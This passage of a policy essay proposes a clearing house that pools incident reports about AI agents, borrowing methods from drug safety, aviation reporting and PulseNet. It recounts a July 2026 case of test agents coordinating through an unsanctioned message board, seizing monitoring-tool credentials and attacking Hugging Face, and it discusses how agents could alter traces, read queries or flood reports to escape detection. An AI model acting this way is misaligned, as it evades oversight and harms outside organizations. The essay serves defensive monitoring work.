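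Because developers are few and hold the most evidence, they should have to use both tiers. Large deployers and cloud companies could follow once the form had been tried. A duty on every small business or hobby forum would be impossible to enforce, so a simple voluntary form makes more sense for them. The states' public reporting channels would be a natural place for that form, but they are designed for critical safety incidents, and a moderator deleting gibberish posts has no reason to think they qualify.

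### More noise, earlier warning

The lower tier would produce far more reports. If 2,000 deployers each send three reports a week, the clearing house gets 6,000. At ten minutes per report, each deployer spends half an hour a week, or 1,000 hours across all deployers. If clearing house staff spend five minutes reading each report, they need another 500 hours, or about 13 people working full time. If a real scheme produces 12 of that week's reports, they are 0.2% of the total.

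That burden is manageable if software does the first comparison and people read only what it selects. Developers are a harder case because they could have far more to report. Axios's sources described tens of thousands of problematic episodes in recent months, and even 20,000 over four months would be more than 160 a day from a handful of companies. For behavior that stays inside a test, developers could send daily counts along with the number of runs. They would file individual forms only when an agent interacted with an outside service or communicated with other agents in an unplanned way.

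Penalties for failing to report can increase the number of uninformative reports. US banks face such penalties for suspicious transactions, so they have reason to report whenever they are in doubt. Financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, according to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. To avoid the same result, regulators should punish organizations for concealing listed behaviors but not for honest mistakes about borderline ones. The clearing house should also drop behaviors from the list if reports of them never help.

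The July 2026 attack gives a rough idea of the benefit. Under a harm threshold, OpenAI's responders would have had nothing to report when they found the message board on June 27. Under the lower tier, they would only have had to say whether agents were using a channel nobody had set up for them, and the clearing house would have had the answer 12 days before the agents' first recorded actions against Hugging Face. That report alone would not have protected Hugging Face, but the clearing house would have known whom to ask after the company's disclosure on July 16.

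The lower tier looks worth trying with a short list and a small group of organizations. The burden is fairly easy to estimate, but the benefit depends on how often real schemes leave such traces, which nobody knows. A trial should therefore measure how many reports lead to a useful match before a government extends the duty to thousands of deployers.

### How much goes unreported

A reporting duty does not guarantee reports. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of side effects reported to drug-safety systems with the number found by other means. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported. In studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

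At that rate, pooling could fail even when many sites see something. Suppose 12 sites notice the same anomaly and each has a 6% chance of reporting it. The clearing house then has a 48% chance of receiving no reports and only about a 16% chance of receiving the two or more needed for a match. If each site had a 50% chance of reporting, the chance of at least two reports would be over 99%. Getting more sites to report may therefore improve early warning more than a better statistical test would.

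Doctors' reasons for not reporting suspected drug reactions resemble an IT department's reasons for not reporting an odd log entry. *Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and Figueiras, 2009) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals. Common attitudes included the belief that only severe reactions need reporting, fear of looking foolish for reporting a suspicion, and the belief that one case could not add to medical knowledge. A system that pools weak signals depends on people rejecting that last belief, so it should tell reporters when their report has matched another.

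The 94% figure should not be applied directly to AI. Most of the studies concern busy professionals who had to recognize a reaction and fill in a form, while software can detect some agent behaviors and report them automatically. On the other hand, an AI developer would be reporting its own product, whereas a doctor who reports a side effect is usually reporting someone else's. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers see most hazards first but have the least institutional incentive to report them.

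### What aviation did about candor

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood what an air traffic clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

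The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national system for such reports in 1975. Pilots had reason to hesitate, because the FAA could suspend their licenses. NASA, which had technical expertise but no power to punish pilots, took over the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million. The system has three main protections:

- **A recipient that is not the regulator.** NASA collects and analyzes the reports, while the FAA pays for the system and makes the rules.
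- **Confidentiality.** NASA analysts can call the reporter to ask questions, then remove names and other identifying details before adding the report to a database.
- **Limited immunity.** The FAA may not use a report to punish its author. If it learns of the violation another way, it can still record it but will waive the penalty if the pilot reported within 10 days, acted inadvertently and has had no violation in the past five years. Accidents and crimes are excluded.

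The volume of reports suggests that pilots trust the system, but it does not show which protection matters most, because NASA's role, confidentiality and immunity have operated together for most of the program's history. Pilots also have an unusually strong motive to file, since a report can save them from a suspension.

Current AI laws differ most from this design in who receives reports. The EU AI Office receives incident reports and also enforces the AI Act. Illinois sends reports to its attorney general, who alone can sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's emergency agency is closer to NASA's position, although it can pass reports to other parts of government. Wei and Heim compare nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, distinguish those run by regulators from those run by other agencies, and discuss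 how mandatory thresholds can work alongside voluntary channels. A two-tier system could send serious events to the regulator and listed behaviors to a separate clearing house.

### Would the protections work for competing AI companies?

It is harder to keep reports confidential for AI developers than for pilots. There are many thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so a description of an unusual test may identify the company even without its name. Removing details would also destroy the evidence needed to match reports. If NASA's analysts had processed Hugging Face's report in their usual way, they might have deleted the host name that pointed to OpenAI. A clearing house should keep indicators and identities under strict access controls, perhaps for a year, and remove them only from what it sends to others.

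**Liability** is the most serious difference. A pilot mainly fears losing a license, while a company may fear a lawsuit from every organization its agents entered. The three state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but that alone does not stop a court from ordering a company to hand them over. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's template for AI incident reports states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. That helps, but it doesn't prevent a plaintiff from using the facts in the report.

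The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is a better model. Under the act, hospitals can send analyses of errors to a patient safety organization, and courts generally can't demand those analyses but can still obtain the patient's original medical records. An AI law could likewise protect the short form while leaving the agent's logs open to victims and regulators.

**Antitrust law** restricts agreements between competitors, including some exchanges of information. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The names of accounts and servers reveal little about prices or business plans. The denominator, a count of agent tasks, is more sensitive because it shows how much business a company is doing. Companies should therefore send it only to the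 clearing house, and only in broad ranges. A joint decision to cut off a customer would carry more legal risk than exchanging indicators, so each company should decide for itself how to respond to a warning.

**Trade secrets** are mostly a concern when companies share full transcripts, system designs or unreleased models, and the short form requires none of these. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a precedent for addressing all three concerns, since it protected companies from lawsuits for sharing threat indicators, exempted that sharing from antitrust law and preserved trade-secret protection. But the act was written for attacks and security flaws, so it might not cover a company's report that its own agent had opened a strange account. It also has an expiry date, and Congress had to revive it after it lapsed in 2025, so companies would need to check that it is in force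 before relying on it.

Employees could report what their companies would rather not, but legal protection for them is narrow. Illinois protects staff responsible for critical safety risks if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who reports an unexplained message board might meet neither condition. Protecting anyone who reports a listed behavior in good faith would close that gap.

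### The case against immunity

Immunity for the underlying conduct would move the cost of an accident from the developer to the victims. Hugging Face had to investigate the attack and clean up its systems, and it would not have recovered any of that cost if OpenAI had reported the attack to a clearing house. Companies would also have less reason to spend money on secure tests if they could avoid a lawsuit by filing a form. They might file hasty, vague reports about everything just to get the protection.

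It is also unclear how much immunity would increase reporting. Fischer and Presta argue that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents hack someone, partly because the main US computer-crime law requires proof of intent. Civil suits remain possible, but companies may have stronger reasons to keep quiet that immunity wouldn't remove, such as embarrassment, customers' reactions and the effort involved. OpenAI and Anthropic both published long accounts of their incidents without immunity, but they did so after the damage, so those accounts don't show that companies would volunteer weak signals.

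The argument for some protection is strongest where there is no victim. A report that agents built a message board in a test would reveal little that anyone could sue over today, but a lawyer may still advise against writing something that could look damning after a later attack. If the law barred the use of the report itself as evidence against its author, lawyers would have much less reason to give that advice, and nobody would lose a claim for compensation.

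This suggests treating the two tiers differently. Short reports of listed behaviors should be confidential and should not be usable against the reporter in court or by a regulator, though the underlying facts could still be proved from other records. Reporting a serious event should not bring immunity, but a regulator could reduce a fine if the report is prompt and complete. A company should lose the protection if it knowingly files a false report, hides part of what it knows or keeps reporting the same failure without fixing it.

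## Matching reports that belong to the same case

A clearing house that receives thousands of short forms a week can count how many describe each behavior and look for a rise, or it can look for reports that share a trace. Counting works only when the rise stands out from the background rate. Matching can work with as few as two reports if unrelated events would hardly ever share the same trace.

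Case counts can falsely suggest an outbreak or miss a real one, as two episodes from food safety show. In June and July 1994, New Jersey's health department received reports of 48 infections with *E. coli* O157:H7, a dangerous gut bacterium, compared with four in the same period of 1993. It looked like a large outbreak, but DNA tests showed that most of the samples were unrelated. The number of reports probably rose because more laboratories had started testing for the bacterium. In Minnesota a year later, the dates of a month's *Salmonella* infections showed no obvious clustering, but the DNA patterns revealed several groups, and investigators traced three of them to local restaurants. *PulseNet* (Swaminathan, Barrett and colleagues, 2001), a paper on the US network that compares the DNA of food-borne bacteria, describes both episodes.

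### How PulseNet makes results comparable

In 1993, hamburgers from a fast-food chain caused an outbreak of *E. coli* O157:H7 in the western United States. A laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compared bacteria from patients with bacteria from the meat. It cut the bacteria's DNA with an enzyme and sorted the pieces by size with an electric field, which left a pattern of bands like a barcode. State health departments then sent the CDC so many samples that results came too late to do much more than confirm what investigators already knew, so the CDC decided to teach the state laboratories to run the test themselves.

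That only helps if every laboratory gets the same pattern from the same bacterium, so PulseNet, which began in 1996 with ten laboratories, gave them all the same protocol. In a trial, eight laboratories tested the same 64 strains and got the expected pattern for 94% to 100% of them. New members must correctly identify known samples before comparing results with the national database. Each distinct pattern gets a code, such as EXHA26.0026, that identifies the bacterium and the enzyme and includes a serial number. If two or more laboratories submit the same or nearly the same pattern within a set period, members see a "recent match" message when they log on.

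Matching is slower when a laboratory is outside the network or changes the protocol. During a 1997 outbreak in Colorado, most member laboratories reported within 48 hours that they had no matching bacteria. Kentucky was not a member, and finding the one related infection there took more than two months. Another time, a laboratory had altered the protocol, and investigators lost several days while it repeated its tests.

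### How PulseNet declares a cluster

By 2019 PulseNet had replaced the band patterns with whole-genome sequencing. For *Salmonella*, it now compares about 3,000 stretches of DNA and counts how many differ between two samples. The working rule in *Interpretation of Whole-Genome Sequencing for Enteric Disease Surveillance and Outbreak Investigation* (Besser, Carleton and colleagues, 2019) requires at least three patients within 60 days whose bacteria differ in no more than 10 of these stretches, with some differing in no more than 5. On July 9, 2020, for example, PulseNet found ten patients in four states whose *Salmonella* showed no differences. *Bi-national outbreak of Salmonella Newport infections linked to onions* describes the investigation that followed.

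The rule seems to capture most outbreaks. Trees, Carleton and colleagues checked 100 confirmed outbreaks and found that 93 fitted it (*Genetic Diversity in Salmonella enterica in Outbreaks of Foodborne and Zoonotic Origin*, 2024). However, PulseNet had detected all 100 because the bacteria's band patterns matched, so outbreaks with more varied bacteria had little chance of entering the sample, and the true share is probably lower.

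Besser and colleagues insist that a match suggests a common source but doesn't prove one. Two patients with the same strain may have caught it by different routes, so investigators still have to interview them and find a food they both ate.

### Does it prevent illness?

According to CDC's *About Whole Genome Sequencing*, identifying an outbreak could take up to 39 days before PulseNet and now takes about 16. The comparison isn't fair, because the first figure is a maximum and the second is typical, but it is believable that identification has become faster.

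*An Economic Evaluation of PulseNet* (Scharff, Besser and colleagues, 2016) estimated how many illnesses PulseNet prevented. States had joined at different times, so the researchers could use data from 1994 to 2009 to see whether reported illness fell as states took part. After adjusting for undiagnosed and unreported illnesses, they credited PulseNet with preventing 266,522 *Salmonella* infections, 9,489 *E. coli* infections and 56 *Listeria* infections a year, and estimated the savings at $507 million a year. Faster recalls prevented about 19,800 more illnesses and saved $37 million. The network cost public health agencies $7.3 million a year.

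The *Salmonella* figure is large for a country with roughly a million such infections a year. If the states that joined early were also improving food safety in other ways, the method would attribute some of the resulting benefit to PulseNet. The recall estimate is much smaller and depends on a more direct mechanism. Even those savings are about five times the cost.

Most of the estimated benefit comes from better information and from companies taking more care once investigators could trace an outbreak to them. AI developers might respond similarly if other organizations could trace stray agents to them. Tracing would have to be much faster, though, because the attack on Hugging Face was over in less than five days.

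### Applying the method to AI agents

A clearing house for AI reports could follow PulseNet's steps fairly closely:

1. **Agree on a format.** Members record host names in full and in lower case, times in UTC, and model versions exactly as the developer publishes them.
2. **Test the members.** The clearing house sends each one a sample log that contains known traces and checks that the resulting form is correct.
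3. **Compare automatically.** Software checks each new report against all earlier ones and alerts staff when a rare indicator recurs.
4. **Open a case by rule.** Two reports from different organizations that share one rare indicator would be enough.
5. **Ask everyone to look.** Members search their logs for the indicator and reply even if they find nothing, as PulseNet's laboratories did in 1997.
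6. **Widen the search.** Once staff confirm a link, they can include reports that match less closely.

For local outbreaks, the Minnesota Integrated Food Safety Center of Excellence's *Prioritization of Whole Genome Sequencing clusters for investigation* (2023) recommends counting only patients from different households, since one family dinner can make several people ill. The AI equivalent is to check whether two organizations share a supplier that runs the same agent for both.

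A 60-day limit would be too strict for matching AI reports. The first SolarWinds traces came to light months apart, so a shared rare indicator should count toward a match even if the earlier report is old. Besser and colleagues suggest that PulseNet may also need to reconsider its time limit, because sequencing is now so specific.

The main difference from bacteria is that agents have no genome. Their closest equivalent is the model version, but millions of unrelated agents may run the same one, so it is more like a bacterium's species than its strain. Evidence that distinguishes one case from another has to come from what agents use and leave behind, much of which they can deliberately change. Nobody has published frequencies for these fields, so the ratings below are rough judgments.

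| Field | How rare a shared value is | How long it lasts | Could an agent change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Common | Weeks to months | Only by moving its work to another model |
| Agent framework (the software that runs the agent) | Common | Months | Rarely; its operator could |
| Tool | Common, unless custom-built | Months | Yes, if it has alternatives |
| Behavior class | Common | As long as the plan needs it | Only by acting differently |
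| Time | Common alone, useful with other fields | Minutes to hours | Yes, by waiting |
| Outside account | Rare | Until someone closes it | Yes, by opening another |
| Host name | Rare for a private server, common for a popular site | Months to years | It can use another outside server but rarely rename its developer's |
| Hash of shared text | Very rare for a long passage | As long as agents reuse the text | Yes, by altering one character |

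A *hash* is a short code that a formula computes from a piece of data. Identical texts give identical hashes, but changing a single letter gives a completely different hash. Members could reduce this problem by hashing every run of eight words instead of the whole message, so that two edited copies would still share many hashes. PulseNet gained a similar advantage from sequencing. It had discouraged using near matches between band patterns because they were unreliable, but it can use near matches between genomes and so detect outbreaks of only two or three people.

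The fields that are hardest for an agent to change mostly have common values, while accounts and texts are rare but easy to replace. A clearing house should therefore collect both kinds of field. Agents that don't know anyone is comparing their traces may not vary them, as on the German wiki.

### How much a match is worth

In the earlier example, 12 of the 6,000 reports in a week came from one scheme. The 6,000 reports form about 18 million pairs, of which 66 are from the scheme. Before any fields are compared, the odds that a random pair belongs together are therefore about 1 to 273,000.

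Suppose two reports name the same model version, which appears in 30% of unrelated reports. If reports from one scheme share a version 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3, or 3. A private host name might appear in 1 of 100,000 unrelated reports. Even if reports from one scheme share it half the time, the ratio is 0.5/0.00001, or 50,000. The last row of the table adds an account name shared by half of the scheme's reports and found in 1 of 10,000 unrelated reports.

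| What two reports share | Likelihood ratio | Odds that they belong together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing compared yet | 1 | 1 to 273,000 |
| Model version | 3 | 1 to 91,000 |
| Host name | 50,000 | 1 to 5.5 |
| Host name and account name | 50,000 × 5,000 | About 900 to 1 |

The host name match is as strong evidence as about ten independent matches on fields as common as the model version. Alone, it gives only a 15% chance that the reports belong to the same case, but that is more than enough to justify asking both organizations for more detail.

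The last row holds only if the two matches are independent. If everyone who uses a certain server also gets the same account name, the second match adds no information. A match can also establish less than it seems to. The host name that appeared in both companies' investigations in July 2026 showed whose agents had attacked Hugging Face, but every agent in OpenAI's test used that server, so the name could not show which of them were working together.

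The frequencies are the weakest part of the calculation. Besser and colleagues explain that forensic scientists can calculate the chance of a false match between two people's DNA because they know how common each variant is and these frequencies hardly change. Nobody can do this for bacteria, which change constantly and whose total number is unknown. Agents' traces are more like bacteria in this respect, so a clearing house should use such ratios to decide which pairs to examine first, not as exact probabilities.

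Common values still deserve some attention. In *Key Points Cluster Prioritization* (2023), Minnesota's food safety center considers a new or rare strain more likely to indicate a shared source, but warns against dismissing common strains because they cause outbreaks too.

Software that links reports in chains can put unrelated reports in the same case. If report A shares an account with B, and B shares a tool with C, the software may group all three even though A and C have nothing in common. PulseNet has this problem with some *Salmonella* types. Trees and colleagues describe how two separate groups can merge when new samples fall between them. Linking reports only through rare indicators would prevent most false chains.

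### Duplicates and missing fields

If a hospital and its software supplier both report the same stray account, their forms will match on nearly everything, and a system that doesn't check for duplicates will count one event as two pieces of evidence. The reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose gives each incident a number that later reports can cite. This works for updates from one organization, but the hospital and its supplier may not know about each other's reports. Software should therefore flag pairs of reports in which the agent, the time and the outside service all match. Staff can then link the two forms and count them as one event. They should keep both, because one may contain details that the other lacks.

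A blank field should have a likelihood ratio of 1, since it provides no evidence either way. In the example above, by contrast, two reports that name different model versions have a ratio of 0.1/0.7, which makes a common origin about seven times less likely. Software that treats a blank as a mismatch would wrongly separate reports from the organizations with the poorest records. Sidhu and colleagues' template would help prevent this, because it lets reporters mark dates and some other entries as known, estimated or unknown.

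Some reporters can't fill in the model version because they never see it. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, recommend recording exact identifiers for models and data, and point out that reporters, who may only be users of the system, must have access to the version number.

### Incompatible categories

Existing AI incident collections sort events differently. Some of the classification systems that Sidhu and colleagues reviewed classify causes, and others classify harms. The AI Incident Database hosts several of these systems but has not applied any of them to all its entries. Reasonable people may also classify the same incident differently. Categories can become outdated too, and a system based on the AI methods of ten years ago would now put most incidents under "other".

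The official forms also differ. The European Commission's template focuses on identifying the product, while the OECD's covers more about how people were using it and whether several systems were interacting. Bieringer and colleagues found that none of the OECD's 29 fields concerns who carried out an attack or how capable they were. There is also no settled rule for whether the same failure at 20 companies counts as one incident or 20. McGregor's *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a US standards agency workshop in May 2026, still listed common data fields among the work to be done.

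The clearing house should match reports on raw indicators, such as account names, and use categories mainly to narrow a search. An account name is the same string whether the reporter files the event under "privacy", "security" or "malfunction". Sidhu and colleagues argue that having several classification systems can be useful because they answer different questions. That is reasonable for research, but using several systems makes categories a poor basis for matching.

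### Matching without handing over raw data

Companies may refuse to send account names and server addresses to a central database. They have three main alternatives, and each reveals something.

**Exchanging hashes** is the simplest method. Each member hashes its indicators and sends only the hashes to the clearing house, which compares them. The format rules become even more important, because "Server1" and "server1" produce different hashes. Anyone with the list can still uncover indicators by hashing likely values and looking for matches. A single computer can quickly try all 4.3 billion addresses in the older internet address system. Adding a secret key to the formula stops outsiders from doing this, but not a member who knows the key. The clearing house also learns which members have indicators in common, even if it can't read the indicators.

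**Private set intersection** is a family of cryptographic methods for finding the items that two organizations' lists have in common without revealing the rest. In one version, each organization scrambles its own list with a secret key, exchanges lists with the other, and scrambles the list it receives. The order of scrambling doesn't matter, so an item on both lists ends up as the same code, and neither side can guess the other's remaining items without the other's key. Each side still learns the matches and usually the length of the other's list. A dishonest member could also add guesses to its list to check whether the other has them. The basic method compares two lists at a time, and 2,000 members would form almost two million pairs, so it suits a few large developers and cloud companies better than it suits a group that includes every deployer.

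**Sending the query to the data** avoids collecting records in one place. The FDA uses this approach in Sentinel, its system for studying the safety of medical products in insurance claims and health records. Under the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*, each partner keeps its records behind its own firewall and converts a copy to a common format. An operations center sends all partners the same program. Partners review the program before running it and check the results before returning them (HDRN Canada slides, 2024). The center then combines the results. Partners normally send only summaries, but they may send details about unnamed individuals when a question requires it. The FDA usually does not learn which partner supplied which result.

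The FDA chose this design because it needed organizations to share data voluntarily. *Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons* attributes their participation to choices like this one. AI companies may also need to be persuaded to share data.

Sentinel's method leaks information in both directions. A result of "one event" from a small hospital may reveal whom it concerns, and every member can see from the query what the clearing house is looking for. The second leak is more serious with AI agents than with drugs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's own monitoring tool, and agents with such access might read the query and change the account name it searches for. Members should therefore run queries on systems that their agents cannot reach.

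A query also requires someone to know what to look for. Sentinel can check a suspicion about a particular drug, but nobody can query an account name until someone has noticed the account. A clearing house could use hashes or private set intersection to find an initial match, then send a query to see how far the trace has spread.

### Project Aurora

Banking provides the clearest comparison of separate and pooled detection. Money launderers move funds through accounts at several banks so that no single bank sees the whole route. *Project Aurora* (Bank for International Settlements, 2023) estimates that $2 trillion to $5 trillion is laundered each year and that authorities seize about 1% of it. These figures are rough because laundering is concealed.

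The project team generated artificial payment records for people, businesses and banks in several countries and planted complex laundering schemes among them. The team ran machine-learning models on three views of the data: what one bank could see, what all the banks in one country could see, and what was visible across borders. It judged each view by how much of the laundering the models found and how many innocent accounts the models flagged.

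Detection worked better with pooled data than with data from a single bank. The best results came from combining data across borders and analyzing the network of payments instead of each account's behavior alone. The team also tested ways to protect the data. Some used encryption that allows calculations on data without revealing it, and others used federated learning, in which each participant trains a shared model on its own records and passes on only what the model has learned. BIS acknowledges that keeping data in each country could make detection less effective, but an international database would face considerable legal obstacles.

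Aurora supports linking reports into a network, but it can't show how much a clearing house for AI would gain from doing this. The team added the laundering schemes to the data and made some cross banks and borders, so a wider view was almost bound to help. They also knew exactly which accounts were involved, which a real bank rarely does. Real launderers change their methods when banks start to catch them. BIS calls real-world data "crucial for understanding the feasibility and impact" of the approach.

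A test on invented agent reports would have the same weaknesses, and differences in record-keeping would add another. Banks record payments in broadly similar ways, but a hospital, a wiki and an AI developer may describe the same agent in reports that share no fields.

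## Testing whether a behavior is reported more than expected

Matching works only when reports share a rare trace, and many will not. A dozen organizations might each report that an agent contacted another agent unprompted, but their reports might have no account name, server or text in common. If several of those agents run on the same model version, the clearing house can still check whether that version accounts for more such reports than expected.

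Drug regulators usually don't know how many people took a drug, so they compare the reports about it with reports about other drugs. This is called *disproportionality analysis*. Suppose 3% of the reports about one drug mention liver damage, against 0.5% of the reports about all other drugs. That gap is a reason to read the reports closely. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* says that the European Union continuously screens its drug-reaction database this way, and that such methods can detect a problem years before manual review does. The same method can be applied to AI agents, with a model version in place of the drug and a class of behavior in place of the side effect.

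### The table and three measures

The analysis sorts every report in the pool into one of four cells:

| | Describes the behavior | Describes something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports about model X | a | b | a + b |
| Reports about all other models | c | d | c + d |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) is the share of model X's reports that describe the behavior, divided by the same share for all other models:

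PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) replaces each share with odds, meaning the number of reports that describe the behavior for each report that does not:

ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d)

When the behavior is rare, the two ratios are almost equal.

The *information component* (IC) compares a with the expected count E, which is how many reports would fall in that cell if model and behavior were unrelated. With N as the total number of reports:

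E = (a + b)(a + c) / N

IC = log₂(a / E)

An IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many and 2 means four times as many.

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, give these formulas with the thresholds in common use. The best-known thresholds come from Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, who tested them on British drug reports. A pair of drug and side effect raises an alert if it has at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four cells are from what we would expect if drug and side effect were unrelated:

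χ² = N(ad − bc)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Chance alone produces a value of 4 or more slightly less than 5% of the time. *Signals of interstitial lung disease with novel antineoplastic agents in ovarian cancer* (2026) still uses all three criteria.

### Model X

In this invented example, a clearing house has pooled 20,000 reports. Of these, 400 concern model X, and 12 of the 400 describe unrequested contact with another agent. Of the other 19,600 reports, 98 describe such contact.

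| | Unrequested contact | Something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other models | 98 | 19,502 | 19,600 |

Unrequested contact makes up 3% of the reports about model X and 0.5% of all other reports, so the PRR is 6. The ROR is 6.2, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.4 to 11.3. Chi-squared is about 45, or about 40 with Yates's correction, an adjustment for small counts. The expected count is 400 × 110 / 20,000 = 2.2, so model X has more than five times as many of these reports as expected. The result easily meets all three criteria.

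If the 12 reports come from 12 organizations, each organization has only one, which is below the minimum of three. Each would also lack the other 19,988 reports needed for comparison. A hospital that has seen its agent contact another agent once can't tell whether this is unusual for model X.

The table would look the same if all 12 reports came from one company with a badly configured agent. A clearing house should therefore count organizations as well as reports. The World Health Organization's drug-monitoring center in Uppsala, Sweden, does something similar. *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a scoring system that considers whether there are more reports than expected, how widely they are spread geographically, and how recent and complete they are. In a trial of the system that began in May 2014, a drug-reaction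 pair was eligible only if it had reports from at least two countries.

A second set of tables could have outside services in the rows instead of model versions. If agents running on several models were coordinating through one file-sharing site, reports about them would be divided among several model rows and might not stand out in any, but the row for that site could reveal them.

### Why small counts need shrinkage

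Ratios are unreliable when the expected count is tiny. If chance would produce 0.01 reports of some pair, a single report is 100 times the expected number. In *Comparing data mining methods on the VAERS database*, Banks, Woo and colleagues (2005) found 175 pairs of vaccine and symptom in the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) with an infinite PRR, because nobody had reported the symptom after any other vaccine. Of these pairs, 146 had only one report.

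The minimum of three reports is a crude remedy. Bayesian methods instead start from the assumption that most pairs are unremarkable and depart from it only as reports accumulate. Andrew Bate and colleagues developed the information component on this basis for the World Health Organization's database. A common simplified version adds half a report to both counts:

Shrunken IC = log₂[(a + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)]

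The single report above now gives a ratio of 1.5/0.51, or about 3 instead of 100. Model X's ratio falls only from 5.5 to 4.6, which gives a shrunken IC of about 2.2. With 120 reports against 22 expected, the adjustment would hardly change the ratio.

The usual alert rule requires the lower end of the IC's 95% interval to be above 0. For model X it is about 1.2, so even the low estimate is more than twice the expected number of reports. For the single report it is −2.2, so there is no alert.

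William DuMouchel's method, which the FDA has used, estimates the amount of shrinkage from the database. It assumes that the true ratios for all pairs come from a mixture of two groups, one clustered near 1 and one widely spread. It then pulls each observed ratio toward typical values, most strongly when there is little data. The usual rule is to flag a pair if the lower end of the resulting 90% interval is at least 2.

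A more cautious rule takes longer to flag a behavior. Three reports where 0.5 are expected would satisfy Evans and colleagues' criteria but leave the lower end of the IC interval slightly below 0. A clearing house that wants early warning might use the looser rule to choose which reports a person reads, and the stricter one to choose what it shares externally.

### What a high ratio can't tell us

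**The ratio doesn't measure how often a behavior occurs.** Suppose customers give models X and Z a million tasks each, and each model draws 12 reports of unrequested contact. Model X draws 388 other reports, but Z also writes faulty code and draws 2,388. In the same pool of 20,000 reports, X's ratio is 6 and Z's is about 0.9, although their agents contacted others equally often. A model can have a high ratio for one behavior because it draws few reports about anything else. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using these measures to compare the safety of two drugs, and using them to rank AI models would be just as misleading. Calculating a rate requires a denominator, such as the number of tasks, and even then many events will go unreported.

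**The kind of work may explain the difference.** Diabetes drugs can appear to cause pancreatitis because people with diabetes already have a higher risk of it. Similarly, customers may choose model X for software in which many agents work side by side. Suppose such software accounts for 300 of model X's 400 reports, including all 12 about contact, and for 2,000 of the other models' reports, including 80 about contact. Within that group, the share about contact is 4% for both model X and the others, so the ratio is 1 and the alert disappears.

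A restricted comparison can hide a real problem. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug that damages the heart. It stands out when compared with all drugs, but may not when compared only with other cancer drugs, because many of them also damage the heart. They recommend starting with the full database and using restricted comparisons as a check. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* reports that PROTECT, a European research project, got better results by analyzing subgroups, such as age groups or countries, separately than by adjusting for them in one combined figure. For agents, that would mean separate tables for coding, customer service and research.

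**Publicity inflates report counts.** After a news story about model X's agents contacting each other, deployers may search old logs and report events they would otherwise have ignored. The effect can spread to similar products. When the manufacturer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin over muscle damage, reports of that damage also rose for related drugs. Comparing the ratio before and after the story can help isolate the effect of publicity, and Cutroneo and colleagues note that recent studies have found publicity less damaging to signal detection than people once feared. A clearing house also creates publicity when it asks members to look for a behavior. It should tag the reports that follow and keep them out of the table, or reports prompted by its own request will seem to confirm the alert.

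**One heavily reported problem can mask another.** Suppose a widely publicized failure adds 600 reports of unrequested contact by agents running on model Y. The behavior now makes up 698 of the 20,200 reports about models other than X, or 3.5%. Model X's ratio falls from 6 to 0.87, although nothing about model X has changed. Recalculating without model Y's reports would reveal model X's problem again.

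Many unrelated complaints about model X have a similar effect. If an update slows the model and 2,000 people report that, the 12 contact reports become 0.5% of all reports about it, and the ratio falls to 1. Agents or a single person could exploit this by provoking many trivial reports.

**Comparing models doesn't reveal a behavior common to all of them.** Banks and colleagues point out that nearly all injected vaccines cause soreness where the needle goes in, so no vaccine stands out for it. If agents on every model began leaving notes for one another in the same month, all the ratios could stay near 1. Detecting the change requires comparing reports with those from earlier months instead of with those for other models.

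**New behaviors have no category.** The table can count a behavior only if the reporting form has a category for it. If there is no category for agents using a library's search box to leave messages, for example, reports of this will be split among "spam", "malfunction" and "other". The clearing house should keep the free-text descriptions and regularly have someone read the reports filed under "other". Software could group similar descriptions into a new category and build a table from it. But a category created to fit a striking set of reports will always make those reports look unusual, so only later reports can fairly test whether the behavior is reported more than expected.

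### Five thousand comparisons

If Model X is one of 100 model versions and there are 50 classes of behavior, the clearing house has 5,000 pairs of model version and behavior to check.

Suppose no model is especially prone to any behavior, and the 20,000 reports are spread evenly, so that every model-behavior pair has an expected count of 4. With Yates's correction, a pair needs nine reports to meet Evans and colleagues' criteria. A pair reaches nine or more by chance about 2% of the time, so the screen produces around 100 false alerts. At two working days per alert, one investigator would need most of a year to check them. In a real database, the number could be lower, because many pairs would have much smaller expected counts and would rarely reach the criteria's minimum of three reports.

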